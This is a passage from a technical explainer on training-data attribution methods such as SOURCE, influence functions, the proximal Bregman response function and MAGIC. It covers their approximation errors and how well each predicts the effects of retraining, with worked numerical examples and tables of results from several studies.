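Computing the exponential is also harder with Adam. EK-FAC provides the eigenvectors of H but not those of the combined matrix that the exponential requires. Bae and colleagues therefore use a diagonal approximation of H in the exponential and keep EK-FAC for H⁻¹g. In the SGD version, 1 − e^(−ηKσ) and σ shrink together in flat directions, which keeps their ratio finite. When the two come from different approximations of H, they may not shrink together, so the formula could overestimate the response in a flat direction.

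### Errors from the approximations

**Changing gradients and Hessians.** The one-parameter quadratic used earlier shows the effect of averaging. The average curvature is 0.01, while the example's own curvature and its gradient at the optimum are both 1. Training starts one unit above or below the optimum and runs for 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.5. The responses are in units of −1/N.

| Calculation | Start above (e₀ = 1) | Start below (e₀ = −1) |
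|---|---|---|
| Exact unrolling | 100.2 | 26.4 |
| One segment, gradient averaged over all steps | 103.2 | 23.2 |
| Two segments, gradients averaged over all steps | 100.8 | 25.6 |
| One segment, checkpoints at steps 100 and 200 | 94.0 | 32.5 |
| Two segments, one checkpoint at the end of each | 92.1 | 34.3 |
| Implicit formula at step 200 | 136.7 | 63.3 |

The path-dependent term no longer appears separately in the SOURCE formula, but the average gradient preserves most of its effect. A second segment removes most of the remaining error when all steps are available, but makes the estimates slightly worse when there are only two checkpoints. Checkpoints saved at the end of each interval miss the start of training, where this example's gradient differs most from its final value, and dividing the run into more segments does not recover that information.

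Averaging also affects steep directions, where only the most recent gradients should matter. At the end of the first stage of the two-stage calibration run, SOURCE gives an intercept response of 0.50, while exact unrolling gives 0.48. SOURCE differs because its average includes large gradients from early steps whose effect had already disappeared.

Bae and colleagues acknowledge that successive steps are not independent, because each starts from the parameters the previous one produced. A run that enters a flat region is likely to stay there for a while. Suppose that in some direction, half of all runs have zero curvature throughout a segment and the other half have curvature 0.02. With ηK = 100, an average of 57% of the earlier influence remains after the segment, but SOURCE uses the average curvature of 0.01 and predicts 37%. In one dimension, persistent differences in curvature between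 runs always make SOURCE underestimate the remaining influence, because the average of e^(−x) is at least e to the minus average of x. Adding segments does not remove the error, because the formula still multiplies averages.

The derivation also assumes that each batch is drawn with replacement. Most training programs instead shuffle the data and go through all of it once per epoch, so the batches within an epoch are not independent.

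Replacing (1 − ησ)^K with e^(−ηKσ) usually causes little error. For a segment of 100 steps, the difference is less than 0.003 whenever ησ is between 0 and 1. Ali and colleagues quote a general bound for the same substitution in least squares, but it grows like the exponential of ηK times the largest eigenvalue. For 200 steps of the calibration fit, that factor is about 10⁴³, whereas the actual error in the slope multiplier is 0.15%. The substitution is less reliable for short segments with large steps. If ησ = 1.9, 35% of a displacement remains after ten steps, but the exponential gives almost none.

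SOURCE uses the EK-FAC approximation in every segment, so it is subject to EK-FAC's errors. But the Gauss-Newton matrix that EK-FAC approximates has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses. With a negative eigenvalue of −0.1 and ηK = 100, the exponential would magnify earlier influence 22,000-fold.

Bae and colleagues give no bound on the combined error. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) has the closest result, which bounds the error of exact unrolling in predicting the effect of removing an example. It tightens the 2019 bound by Hara and colleagues by assuming that the learning rate decays and that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian falls at least as fast as 1/√t. If the learning rate also falls like 1/√t, step t can magnify existing error by at most 1 + c/t for some constant c. The bound on total magnification over T steps is then a power of T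 instead of an exponential in √T. This result does not cover SOURCE's averaging or its independence assumption, so the evidence for SOURCE's accuracy comes from experiments.

### Checkpoints and computation

In most of their experiments, Bae and colleagues saved six checkpoints and used three equal segments, for the early, middle and late parts of training. The calculation has four steps:

1. Fit EK-FAC at every checkpoint and average the results within each segment.
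2. Compute the gradient of the query at the final parameters.
3. For each segment, multiply this gradient by the exponentials of all later segments, and then by the segment's own (I − exp(−ηKH))H⁻¹.
4. Take the dot product with each training example's average gradient in that segment, and add the results over the segments.

The MNIST run described above would need 6 stored models instead of 1,920. The program does not need a record of which batches contained the example, because it estimates the average effect over all batch orders. For the same reason, its estimate is the same whether the example was used at the start or the end of a segment.

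SOURCE takes about as much computation as running EK-FAC influence functions once per checkpoint, so about six times as much as a single run in these experiments. Attributing behaviour to only one training stage takes less computation, because the training examples' gradients are needed only at that stage's checkpoints. For large numbers of queries, Bae and colleagues suggest storing compressed gradients, as TRAK does.

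They also propose a faster variant, FAST-SOURCE, which averages the parameters within each segment and computes one set of gradients and one EK-FAC approximation at that average. With three segments, this takes three times the computation of influence functions. If the loss is quadratic, the gradient is linear in the parameters, so FAST-SOURCE gives the same average gradient as full SOURCE. This isn't guaranteed for neural networks. In tests on four tasks, FAST-SOURCE generally predicted the results of retraining less well than full SOURCE but better than influence functions. When Wang and colleagues combined SOURCE with ASTRA, they tried estimating the average curvature from averaged parameters and from a reduced set of checkpoints, and found no meaningful difference in the few settings they tested.

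Quirke and colleagues' Bergson library includes what they describe as the first open-source implementation of SOURCE. Users need the intermediate checkpoints, the learning rates, the number of steps and, for Adam, the preconditioner. Bae and colleagues recommend implicit methods when these details are unavailable.

Pretraining a large language model is a harder case even with full records. The largest model in the 2024 experiments was GPT-2, with about 120 million parameters, and Bae and colleagues only fine-tuned it. They warn that gradients and Hessians may change drastically while large transformers are pretrained, so it may not be reasonable to treat them as constant over a third of the run. More segments would help but would require more checkpoints and computation. Bae and colleagues suggest automatically placing the boundaries where the gradients or Hessians change most, but leave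 this to future work.

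## What breaks when the loss is not convex?

A neural network's loss can curve downward in some directions, which gives its Hessian negative eigenvalues. The Neumann series diverges in those directions. In a direction with curvature σ, J terms of the series multiply a vector by (1/σ)[1 − (1 − ασ)^J], which converges as J grows only if σ lies between 0 and 2/α. The table uses α = 0.5, so the upper limit is 4.

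| Curvature σ | 1 − ασ | Exact 1/σ | 10 terms | 100 terms | 101 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1 | none | 5 | 50 | 50.5 |
| −0.1 | 1.05 | −10 | 6.3 | 1,305 | 1,371 |
| 4.2 | −1.1 | 0.24 | −0.38 | −3,281 | 3,609 |

When the curvature is too large, the sum alternates between positive and negative values of growing size. A smaller α fixes this. With α = 0.25, the factor 1 − ασ is −0.05 for σ = 4.2, and the series converges within a few terms. No positive α helps when the curvature is negative, because the factor is then always above 1.

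An exact solver would return −10 for σ = −0.1, but that number is not useful either, because it describes how a local maximum of the loss moves when an example's weight changes. Training moves away from such maxima.

The unrolled derivative contains the same factors, but it is finite after any finite number of steps. If training spends 100 steps in a region with curvature −0.1 at a learning rate of 0.5, an existing displacement grows exponentially with the number of steps, to 131 times its original size. Two runs that entered the region slightly apart would actually separate by the same factor. The series instead applies the curvature at the final parameters in every term, so a thousand terms would multiply the component by about 1.5 × 10²² even if training had only just reached the region.

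### Repairing the implicit formula

Damping alone is a risky fix. For an eigenvalue of −0.1, λ = 0.01 changes the exact inverse from −10 to −11.1, λ = 0.1 makes the inverse undefined, and λ = 0.11 gives +100. The damping has to exceed the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue by a clear margin, and damping that large also suppresses useful curvature in other directions.

The Gauss-Newton matrix drops the Hessian term that causes the negative eigenvalues. For a model with one parameter θ, output θ², target 1 and loss ½(θ² − 1)², the output at θ = 0.5 has slope 1 and second derivative 2, and the error is −0.75. The Hessian is 1² + (−0.75 × 2) = −0.5, while Gauss-Newton keeps only the squared slope, which is 1. At the minimum, θ = 1, the error is zero and both matrices equal 4.

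If the loss is convex in the outputs, adding any positive λ then makes the matrix invertible. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, use this version to choose examples for adjusting a language model's internal activations. They describe the inverse as reducing the weight of directions in which a small change strongly alters the model's predictions on the reference data. As λ grows, the scores approach plain gradient similarity.

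### The proximal Bregman response function

The repaired formula estimates the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the target that Bae and colleagues defined in 2022 to leave out the effect of unfinished training. If training stopped at parameters θₛ, the PBRF is the θ that minimises

(1/N) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θₛ) + (ε/N) × (loss on the example in question) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖².

The sum covers all training examples. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which is the loss at the new output minus its linear approximation around the old output. For half the squared error, the label cancels and Dᵢ equals half the squared difference between the new and old outputs. The sum therefore penalises changes in the model's predictions, and the last term penalises changes in its parameters. Setting ε = −1 raises the loss on one example while these penalties limit changes in the predictions and parameters.

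At ε = 0, θₛ minimises this objective even if training stopped early, so the implicit formula applies. The Gauss-Newton matrix also appears without any approximation. In the Hessian of the sum, the curvature of the network's outputs is multiplied by the slope of the divergence, and that slope is zero at θₛ. The response is

−(1/N)(G + λI)⁻¹ g,

where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix. This is the damped influence formula.

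### Five sources of disagreement with retraining

The PBRF differs from the result of deleting an example and training again. Bae and colleagues split the total disagreement between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original random parameters and retraining from θₛ.
- The proximity gap comes from adding the penalty on distance from θₛ.
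- The non-convergence gap comes from replacing the training loss with the divergences, which takes out the effect of extra training.
- The linearisation error is the difference between the PBRF and its first-order approximation.
- The solver error comes from computing that approximation with LiSSA.

For each model, they removed 20 random examples, one at a time, and measured the average distance between the outputs of successive versions on the training set. The units differ between rows of the table, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

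| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two medical datasets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected network, FashionMNIST | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.7 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 0.000 | 0.31 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.4 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
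| Small transformer, news text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

In the neural networks, almost all the disagreement comes from the three gaps, so a better solver would barely have brought the estimates closer to the results of retraining. The sum of the five numbers is an upper bound on the total disagreement, because differences in opposite directions can cancel.

Correlations on MNIST agree with this. Across five networks, the rank correlation of influence estimates was between −0.08 and 0.12 with retraining from scratch, and between 0.52 and 0.99 with the PBRF. The comparison with retraining is somewhat unfair to the estimates, because the retraining ran for 50% more epochs than the original training.

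Bae and colleagues also tried to remove the effect of extra training by continuing from θₛ twice, once with the example and once without, and taking the difference. On four datasets, the rank correlation between this difference and influence estimates was 0.52 to 0.75, compared with −0.14 to 0.57 for a single continued run. Much of the apparent failure in the single runs therefore came from the additional training.

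"If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?" proposes the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) as an alternative standard for judging influence estimates. The PBRF is suitable for developing solvers and can be enough in practice. In an MNIST subset with random labels on 10% of the images, inspecting the top 20% of images ranked by the PBRF found over 80% of the mislabelled ones, and influence functions performed similarly. But the PBRF is derived from the estimator, so a high correlation with it does not help someone who needs to know what a model trained without the data would do.

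### The fragility debate

The work on the PBRF was partly a reply to *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020). Koh and Liang had reported useful estimates for a small convolutional network, and Basu and colleagues asked how far that success extended. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, because a network for it is small enough that they could invert the exact Hessian. They trained for 60,000 full-batch steps, then removed influential examples one at a time, training for another 7,500 steps from the trained parameters after each removal.

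The rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.97 with weight decay. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular, and the correlation fell to 0.51 with damping of 0.001. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and eight-layer networks also did considerably worse. Replacing the exact inverse with a stochastic solver made little difference. Basu and colleagues attributed part of the decline to larger curvature, which makes the first-order approximation less accurate. On ImageNet, they found that even the retraining measurements were noisy.

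In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times per setting and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. They suggest the earlier result came from a lack of statistical testing. On image data, they found that the estimates were much less accurate in larger networks, which they attribute to how researchers check them. During retraining on MNIST, the test loss made sudden jumps, which they take as a sign that the network had left its original minimum.

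Epifano and colleagues also show two scatter plots with the same rank correlation, 0.85. The estimates follow the measured changes closely in one plot, but many are far off in the other, so a high rank correlation alone doesn't establish a good fit.

Bae and colleagues likewise found no strong relationship between depth and the five discrepancies, but they agree with Basu and colleagues that weight decay helps, since it reduced every discrepancy in their tests. Greater width reduced the linearisation error, while removing more examples at once sharply increased it. More damping lowered the solver error but increased the proximity gap.

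These replies weaken the claim that depth and width themselves make the estimates disagree with retraining. But both found poor agreement in larger networks, so they do not support using the estimates as originally intended. They attribute the disagreement to differences between the local change that the formula describes and what retraining does.

### When a correct derivative predicts poorly

Unrolling avoids the errors that come from assuming training has reached an optimum, but it still extrapolates linearly. On a non-convex loss, removing one example can lead training to a different minimum.

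Suppose the average loss over 100 examples is θ⁴/4 − θ²/2, which has minima at −1 and +1 and a local maximum at 0. Training starts at θ = 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.5 and ends at +1. One example has a constant gradient of −2, so it pushes θ upward. Removing that example moves the local maximum to about 0.02. The starting point is now below it, so training ends near −1.01.

| Steps | θ with the example | θ without it | Actual change | Change predicted by exact unrolling |
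|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.72 | −0.72 | −1.44 | −0.96 |
| Long training | 1.00 | −1.01 | −2.01 | −0.01 |

The derivative is correct in both rows. For long training it equals the implicit response at the minimum, 0.01, and it accurately predicts the effect of small changes in the example's weight. But once the weight is reduced by about half, training switches to the other minimum, which the derivative at full weight can't predict.

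Ilyas and Engstrom state the general requirement as smoothness, meaning that doubling a small change in a training example's weight should roughly double the change in the output. They note that many standard training procedures do not meet this requirement. Estimators that add up scores for individual examples, as nearly all known methods do, cannot predict well in such cases.

Engstrom and colleagues turned the idea into a measurement called metasmoothness. It takes three training runs:

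1. Train with the original settings, and then again after one and two equal steps in some direction, such as a change in the data.
2. For each parameter, check whether the two steps moved it in the same direction. Count +1 if they did and −1 if they did not.
3. Average these values, giving more weight to parameters that moved further in total.

A score of 1 means that every parameter kept moving in the same direction, while erratic training gives scores near 0. The score does not depend on the size of the movements, so in the example with two minima, lowering the weight by 0.4 twice gives a score of 1 even though the second step moves θ about 500 times as far as the first. With millions of parameters, a jump to another minimum is more likely to show up as many changes of direction.

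In tests of ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the standard designs scored poorly for smoothness. The network changes mentioned earlier, such as wider layers and a scaled-down final output, raised the score. Batch size also affected it, and batch normalisation worked better before each activation than after it. The most accurate variants were not always smooth, so the paper recommends searching for accuracy and smoothness together.

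### Overflow in a full training run

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested exact unrolling on language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters, trained from scratch on half web text and half synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, verbal descriptions and code. Training included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The study kept 200 problems of the second kind for testing.

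One experiment used MAGIC, which applies REPLAY's checkpointed reverse calculation to example weights, to score every block of 512 tokens. In the smaller model, the vector that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. At 0.5% per step, a number that starts at 1 exceeds the limit of single-precision arithmetic, about 3 × 10³⁸, after about 17,800 steps. The run had 30,518 steps and the calculation starts from the last one, so it should lose the scores for roughly the first 42% of training. In the experiment, 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined.

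Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues then limited the size of this vector during the reverse calculation, without changing training itself. All the scores became finite, but they hardly predicted the results of retraining: the LDS was 0.22 with one random seed and 0.17 with another. Each value comes from retraining on only 12 subsets, too few to tell a weak correlation from none. The limit also alters the derivative, so this does not test exact unrolling over the full run.

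More precise arithmetic would probably not have helped. At 0.4% growth per step, an early change would grow by a factor of more than 10⁵² over the whole run. Parameters don't actually move that far, so the linear prediction could hold only for extremely small changes in weight.

Changing the training recipe did not solve the problem either. Raising the constant under Adam's square root to 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻² left the model unable to solve any of the 200 test problems, compared with 189 solved under the normal recipe. The model still solved 193 with gradient clipping during training and 194 with a different optimiser, Muon. But no tested setting gave both a capable model and stable scores for the full run.

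### Short windows

Differentiating a short window of training worked much better. For each window, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues started from a saved checkpoint, trained for 100 more steps on new data, and scored only the data used in those steps. To check the scores, they removed a random 1% of the blocks, repeated the 100 steps and measured the loss on eight test problems. They did this 48 times per window. The results for the larger model were as follows:

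| Starting step | Problems solved at the start, out of 200 | Median LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 1,510 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 2,114 | 17 | 0.86 |
| 2,718 | 89 | 0.99 |
| 4,530 | 174 | 0.99 |

A simpler method, the dot product of gradients at the starting checkpoint, scored 0.21 and 0.13 on two windows of this model. The researchers had planned a comparison with SOURCE, but SOURCE exceeded a 24-hour limit while processing its first segment.

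The accuracy of the window scores depended heavily on the training settings. These figures are for the smaller model.

| Blocks per step | Steps | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 25 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| 128 | 100 | 0.85 |
| 256 | 100 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 256 | 200 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 400 | −0.08 |

A window with 64 blocks per step scored 0.08. For a fixed amount of data, smaller batches also mean more steps, so Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues do not name either batch size or the number of steps as the main cause. The constant in Adam's square root was decisive at this scale too. The scores were not finite when the constant was zero, but the LDS was 0.96 when it was 10⁻⁶. With Muon, the LDS was 0.84.

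*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion for other unrolling methods but does not analyze MAGIC. It identifies the learning rate and the length of the training run as the two factors that govern the attribution algorithm's own error.

### Scores that hold for one run

Even the accurate window scores were specific to their run. When Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues changed the batch size, optimiser or damping and scored the same blocks again, the correlations between the old and new rankings were between −0.01 and 0.09. Changing the random seed had a similar effect. So a block that ranks among the most helpful in one run is about as likely as any other block to rank there in the next run.

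Patterns across whole formats were more stable. In the window that began with 17 problems solved, worked examples and isolated facts appeared among both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks at 2.1 to 2.6 times their share of the data, while web text appeared at less than a fifth of its share. Overrepresentation at both ends means that individual blocks had large effects, not that the format helped overall.

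To measure the overall benefit, the researchers deleted 3,200 of 25,600 blocks and trained on the rest for eight epochs, with three seeds per condition. The model solved an average of 148 problems after random blocks were deleted. It solved none without worked examples, 126 without isolated facts, 139 without code, and 144 without verbal descriptions.

Deleting the arithmetic formats ranked the four of them in the same order as the window scores. Two rankings of four items match by chance 1 time in 24, and worked examples had the advantage of sharing the test's format. The match is still notable because deleting a whole format for eight epochs is a far larger change than the 1% removals for which the scores had proved accurate.

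## Which estimator better predicts what retraining does?

Exact unrolling is by far the best predictor of a rerun that keeps the same random choices and leaves out a little of the data. For the average of many new runs, the evidence favours SOURCE over the implicit formula, but those experiments did not include exact unrolling. LDS values from the two kinds of test are not comparable.

### The same run again, or a new one

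Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC with a fixed seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Each retraining run kept the original initial parameters and data order, so any difference between the models came from the training data. Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE against retraining with new random choices and averaged the outputs of several runs for each subset.

| | MAGIC tests (fixed seed) | SOURCE tests (averaged seeds) |
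|---|---|---|
| Retraining runs per subset | 1 | 5 to 100 |
| Data removed | 1% to 20% | Half, in the main comparison |
| Suitable question | Why does this model behave as it does? | What would this data do in future runs? |

When each run uses a new random seed, the expected squared error of a prediction is the squared distance between the prediction and the average output, plus the variance between runs. No estimator can remove that variance. Fixing the seed makes it zero, so a perfect estimator can reach an LDS of 1.

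Averaging over seeds leaves some noise in the measurements. Suppose the true average output varies between subsets with a standard deviation of 1, and randomness between runs has a standard deviation of 5. A perfect predictor of the true average would have a correlation of 0.41 with the measured outputs after 5 runs per subset and 0.89 after 100. Bae and colleagues found that scores rose with more runs. They had enough compute for 100 runs per subset on small regression problems but only 5 on language tasks, so even their own scores are not comparable between tasks.

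Retraining with a fixed seed, on the other hand, puts estimators of the average effect at a disadvantage. If the influence scores from two independent runs have a correlation of 0.1, a perfect estimate of the average effect has a correlation of only 0.32 (the square root of 0.1) with the effects in any one run. The exact derivative of one run has the same correlation with the average effect. Averaging the derivatives of ten runs would raise it to 0.73. A correlation of 0.1 is plausible, since the MathaMAGICal study found almost no agreement between the rankings of text blocks under different seeds.

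Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging the estimates of a perfect fixed-seed method over many seeds would also solve the averaged problem, but that what happens in a particular run can't be determined from an estimate of the average.

### Removing a single example

Deleting one example at a time mostly measures noise when each retraining run makes new random choices. If the effects of individual examples add up, removing different random halves of 10,000 examples produces differences about 50 times as large as removing different single examples. The noise is about the same in both cases, so single removals need roughly 2,500 times as many runs for the same precision. Bae and colleagues found that every estimator's score dropped sharply when they removed only one example.

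A fixed seed makes these small effects measurable. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* repeats a run with the same batches but leaves one example out of one training step. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of target to evaluate a new attribution library. To detect the tiny changes in loss, they had to turn off reduced-precision arithmetic and dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

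Both studies report the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects across individual examples. The LDS instead ranks whole subsets, so a correlation of 0.8 does not mean the same thing in both tests.

### Results with a fixed seed

In Ilyas and Engstrom's experiments, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B after random removals of 1% of the training data. The existing methods they tested, TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions, reached about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. MAGIC's predictions also had the right scale, while those of the other methods were so far off that Ilyas and Engstrom rescaled them before plotting.

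Quirke and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 part of this work with their Bergson library and added two methods, SOURCE and TrackStar. TrackStar is an influence-function method that compresses gradients to handle very large training sets. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, retrained it 400 times and averaged the results over 50 queries.

| Method | LDS | Ordinary (Pearson) correlation |
|---|---|---|
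| MAGIC | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | 0.431 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 0.295 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 0.206 |

The squared ordinary correlations roughly estimate how much of the variation between retrained models each method predicts: 96% for MAGIC, 19% for SOURCE, 9% for EK-FAC and 4% for TrackStar. The 95% confidence intervals for the LDS extend at most 0.04 on either side, so chance does not explain the ordering.

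The choice of target may explain part of the gap. SOURCE estimates an average over data orders, so it cannot predict effects that depend on the order used in this run. However, all the runs start from the same pretrained GPT-2, so results probably vary less across data orders than they would in training from scratch.

MAGIC becomes less accurate as the removals get larger, because its prediction is linear in the example weights. How quickly its accuracy falls depends on the task. In Chen and colleagues' sketching experiments, the exact derivative's LDS on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.91 for removals of 1% to 0.78 for removals of 5%. For a language model fine-tuned on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories, the LDS was above 0.99 at both removal sizes.

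SPELL's sketched estimates lose more of this accuracy when they use fewer reverse calculations. With 500 queries and removals of 1%, going from 100 to 50 reverse calculations lowered its LDS from 0.45 to 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.55 to 0.39 on TinyStories. These losses come entirely from estimating 500 rows of influence scores from too few measurements, because SPELL has the same target and training path as the exact method.

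### Learning rate and optimiser

The large gap in the GPT-2 test does not appear under all training conditions. Liu and colleagues trained three language models on 512 short WikiText passages for 16 steps. For each model, they removed 50 passages one at a time and measured the change in loss on 64 queries. The table shows the average rank correlation between the predicted and measured changes. Dashes mark methods that exceeded the study's limits on memory or disk space.

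| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.845 | – | – |
| AdamW-influence, sampled gradients | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| MAGIC | 0.833 | – | – |
| SOURCE | 0.773 | 0.275 | – |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |
| TrackStar | 0.523 | 0.332 | 0.374 |

AdamW-influence unrolls AdamW, a common version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient update. The sampled version keeps ten random sets of 8,192 gradient entries per layer and averages their scores. Three of the library's developers also worked on AdamW-influence, so an independent comparison would be useful.

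On GPT-2, SOURCE and EK-FAC are much closer to MAGIC here than in the Bergson test. The two tests use different correlations, but the training also differed. The peak learning rate was 0.00001 here and 0.0008 in the Bergson test, which ran for about 288 steps. Gradients and Hessians change little over a short run with small steps, so averaging them or using only the final model introduces less error.

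MAGIC's score of only 0.83 is surprising for such a gentle run. One possible reason is Adam's behaviour in its first few steps. At the first step, Adam divides each gradient entry by its own absolute value, so every parameter moves up or down by the learning rate. The derivative of this step with respect to an example's weight is practically zero, but removing the example can reverse the sign of an entry and move that parameter the other way. Adam's running averages smooth out this behaviour later, but 16 steps leave little time for that.

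On Qwen2.5-1.5B, SOURCE did worse than EK-FAC, even though it used eight checkpoints. Each model's result comes from a single training run, so it is unclear whether this reversal would recur. Still, this result shows that adding checkpoints is not guaranteed to help.

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* trains models with AdamW at different learning rates and compares AdamW-influence with an estimator that assumes the same run used plain SGD.

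| Model and data | Learning rate | Unrolling AdamW | Unrolling as if SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
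| | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Unrolling the correct optimiser helped in every row, but the learning rate often mattered more. At the higher rate on MNIST, even AdamW-influence predicted very little. The study attributes most of the remaining error to the linear approximation, but some of that error may instead come from approximating the Hessian. The SGD estimator replaces each batch's Hessian with an average built from gradients alone, and AdamW-influence extends the same calculation.

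Errors also build up over the steps that follow an example's use. For examples used near the end of training, AdamW-influence ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested on MNIST. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's effect but makes the estimate less accurate. This trade-off also appeared when the researchers used the scores to choose training data in a test on MNIST, where the best number of steps to look ahead was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

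### Results averaged over new runs

Bae and colleagues' 2024 tests give the clearest evidence about the training path, because SOURCE and their version of influence functions use the same EK-FAC approximation of curvature. They removed random halves of the training data on regression, image, text-classification and language-modelling tasks. They also tested TracIn, which sums gradient dot products over several checkpoints and uses no curvature, and TRAK.

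With a single trained model, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task in the main comparison. Averaging scores from ten models improved most methods considerably, and SOURCE still came first except for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. EK-FAC is particularly inaccurate for that network. Wang and colleagues more than doubled the LDS of influence functions there by correcting EK-FAC's errors with ASTRA, which uses no information from earlier in training.

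Most of these models had trained almost to convergence, where the implicit and unrolled estimates should be similar. Bae and colleagues therefore also stopped training after three epochs on two datasets, Concrete and FashionMNIST, in which they had randomised 30% of the labels. SOURCE did best in these tests. Influence functions had done better than TracIn in the earlier tests but did worse here. SOURCE's estimates from a single model usually beat the other methods' ten-model averages, both here and in the two-stage tests.

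The three-epoch experiments combined early stopping with non-convexity, so either or both could have caused the problem. Bae and colleagues report that SOURCE also outperformed influence functions on linear models that had not fully converged. Training a linear model with a standard loss is a convex problem, so unfinished training alone is enough to put the implicit formula at a disadvantage.

They also tested whether the estimators could find the most important examples. For each of 100 correctly classified test examples, they removed the training examples scored as most helpful, retrained with three seeds and checked whether the model now misclassified the test example. Removing the examples SOURCE selected caused more misclassifications than removing those chosen by the other methods, including on CIFAR-10. The difference was largest for unfinished and two-stage training. This test is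 closer to many practical uses than removing random examples is, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of the scores of the remaining training examples.

### Separating target, curvature and path

MAGIC differs from EK-FAC in using exact Hessians, every training step and the actual data order, so comparing its 0.98 with EK-FAC's 0.26 does not show how much accuracy each approximation loses. Some of the other comparisons change only one of these three.

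ASTRA does better on ResNet-9 because it computes the inverse of the curvature matrix more accurately, with the target and the trained model unchanged. Unrolled methods also need accurate curvature. Bae and colleagues concluded that approximating the Hessian well was important for good predictions in a FashionMNIST test that included HYDRA, which leaves out the Hessian of the data loss.

Compressing gradients is a separate source of error. In the GPT-2 test by Liu and colleagues, AdamW-influence scored 0.68 with 512 sampled entries in each set, 0.76 with 8,192 and 0.85 with the full gradient. But a compressed version of EK-FAC scored slightly higher than the full one on GPT-2, at 0.70 against 0.66.

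SOURCE uses the same kind of curvature approximation as EK-FAC but adds checkpoints and learning rates from the training path. Switching from EK-FAC to SOURCE raised the LDS from 0.26 to 0.39 in the Bergson test. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, which ran both methods in the Bergson library, the switch raised the correlation from 0.68 to 0.77 on GPT-2 but lowered it from 0.43 to 0.28 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Recording the path is also of limited use if the estimator assumes the wrong optimiser. For GPT-2 at the lowest learning rate, correcting that assumption raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.84.

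None of these studies compares one set of estimates with both fixed-seed and averaged-seed retraining for the same model. Such an experiment would show how much of SOURCE's shortfall in the Bergson test comes from predicting an average instead of one run. It would also show how many MAGIC runs one has to average to predict new runs better than SOURCE does.

### Finding the source of a fact

Many people use attribution to find the documents from which a model learned a fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built a test for this by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter language model on invented facts. If N documents state a fact, an attribution method's score is the fraction of them among its N highest-ranked documents.

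In one task, the model learned made-up functions that always return the same value. As the number of documents per function rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's score fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. SOURCE stayed below 0.35 throughout. BM25, a standard text-search formula that only compares words, did well because each function had a distinctive name.

A method that does poorly at retrieval may still predict retraining well. If fifty documents contain the same fact, deleting one may hardly change the model's answer, so a low score can correctly predict the effect of that deletion.

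Yu and colleagues found two changes that together raised retrieval scores by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The first replaces the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p, with −log[p/(1 − p)] when computing gradients, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. The cross-entropy gradient is 1 − p times the new one, so a token the model predicts with 99% confidence contributes only a hundredth as much under cross-entropy as under the new loss, even if it states the fact in question. The second change scores a document by its most influential tokens instead of averaging over all of them.

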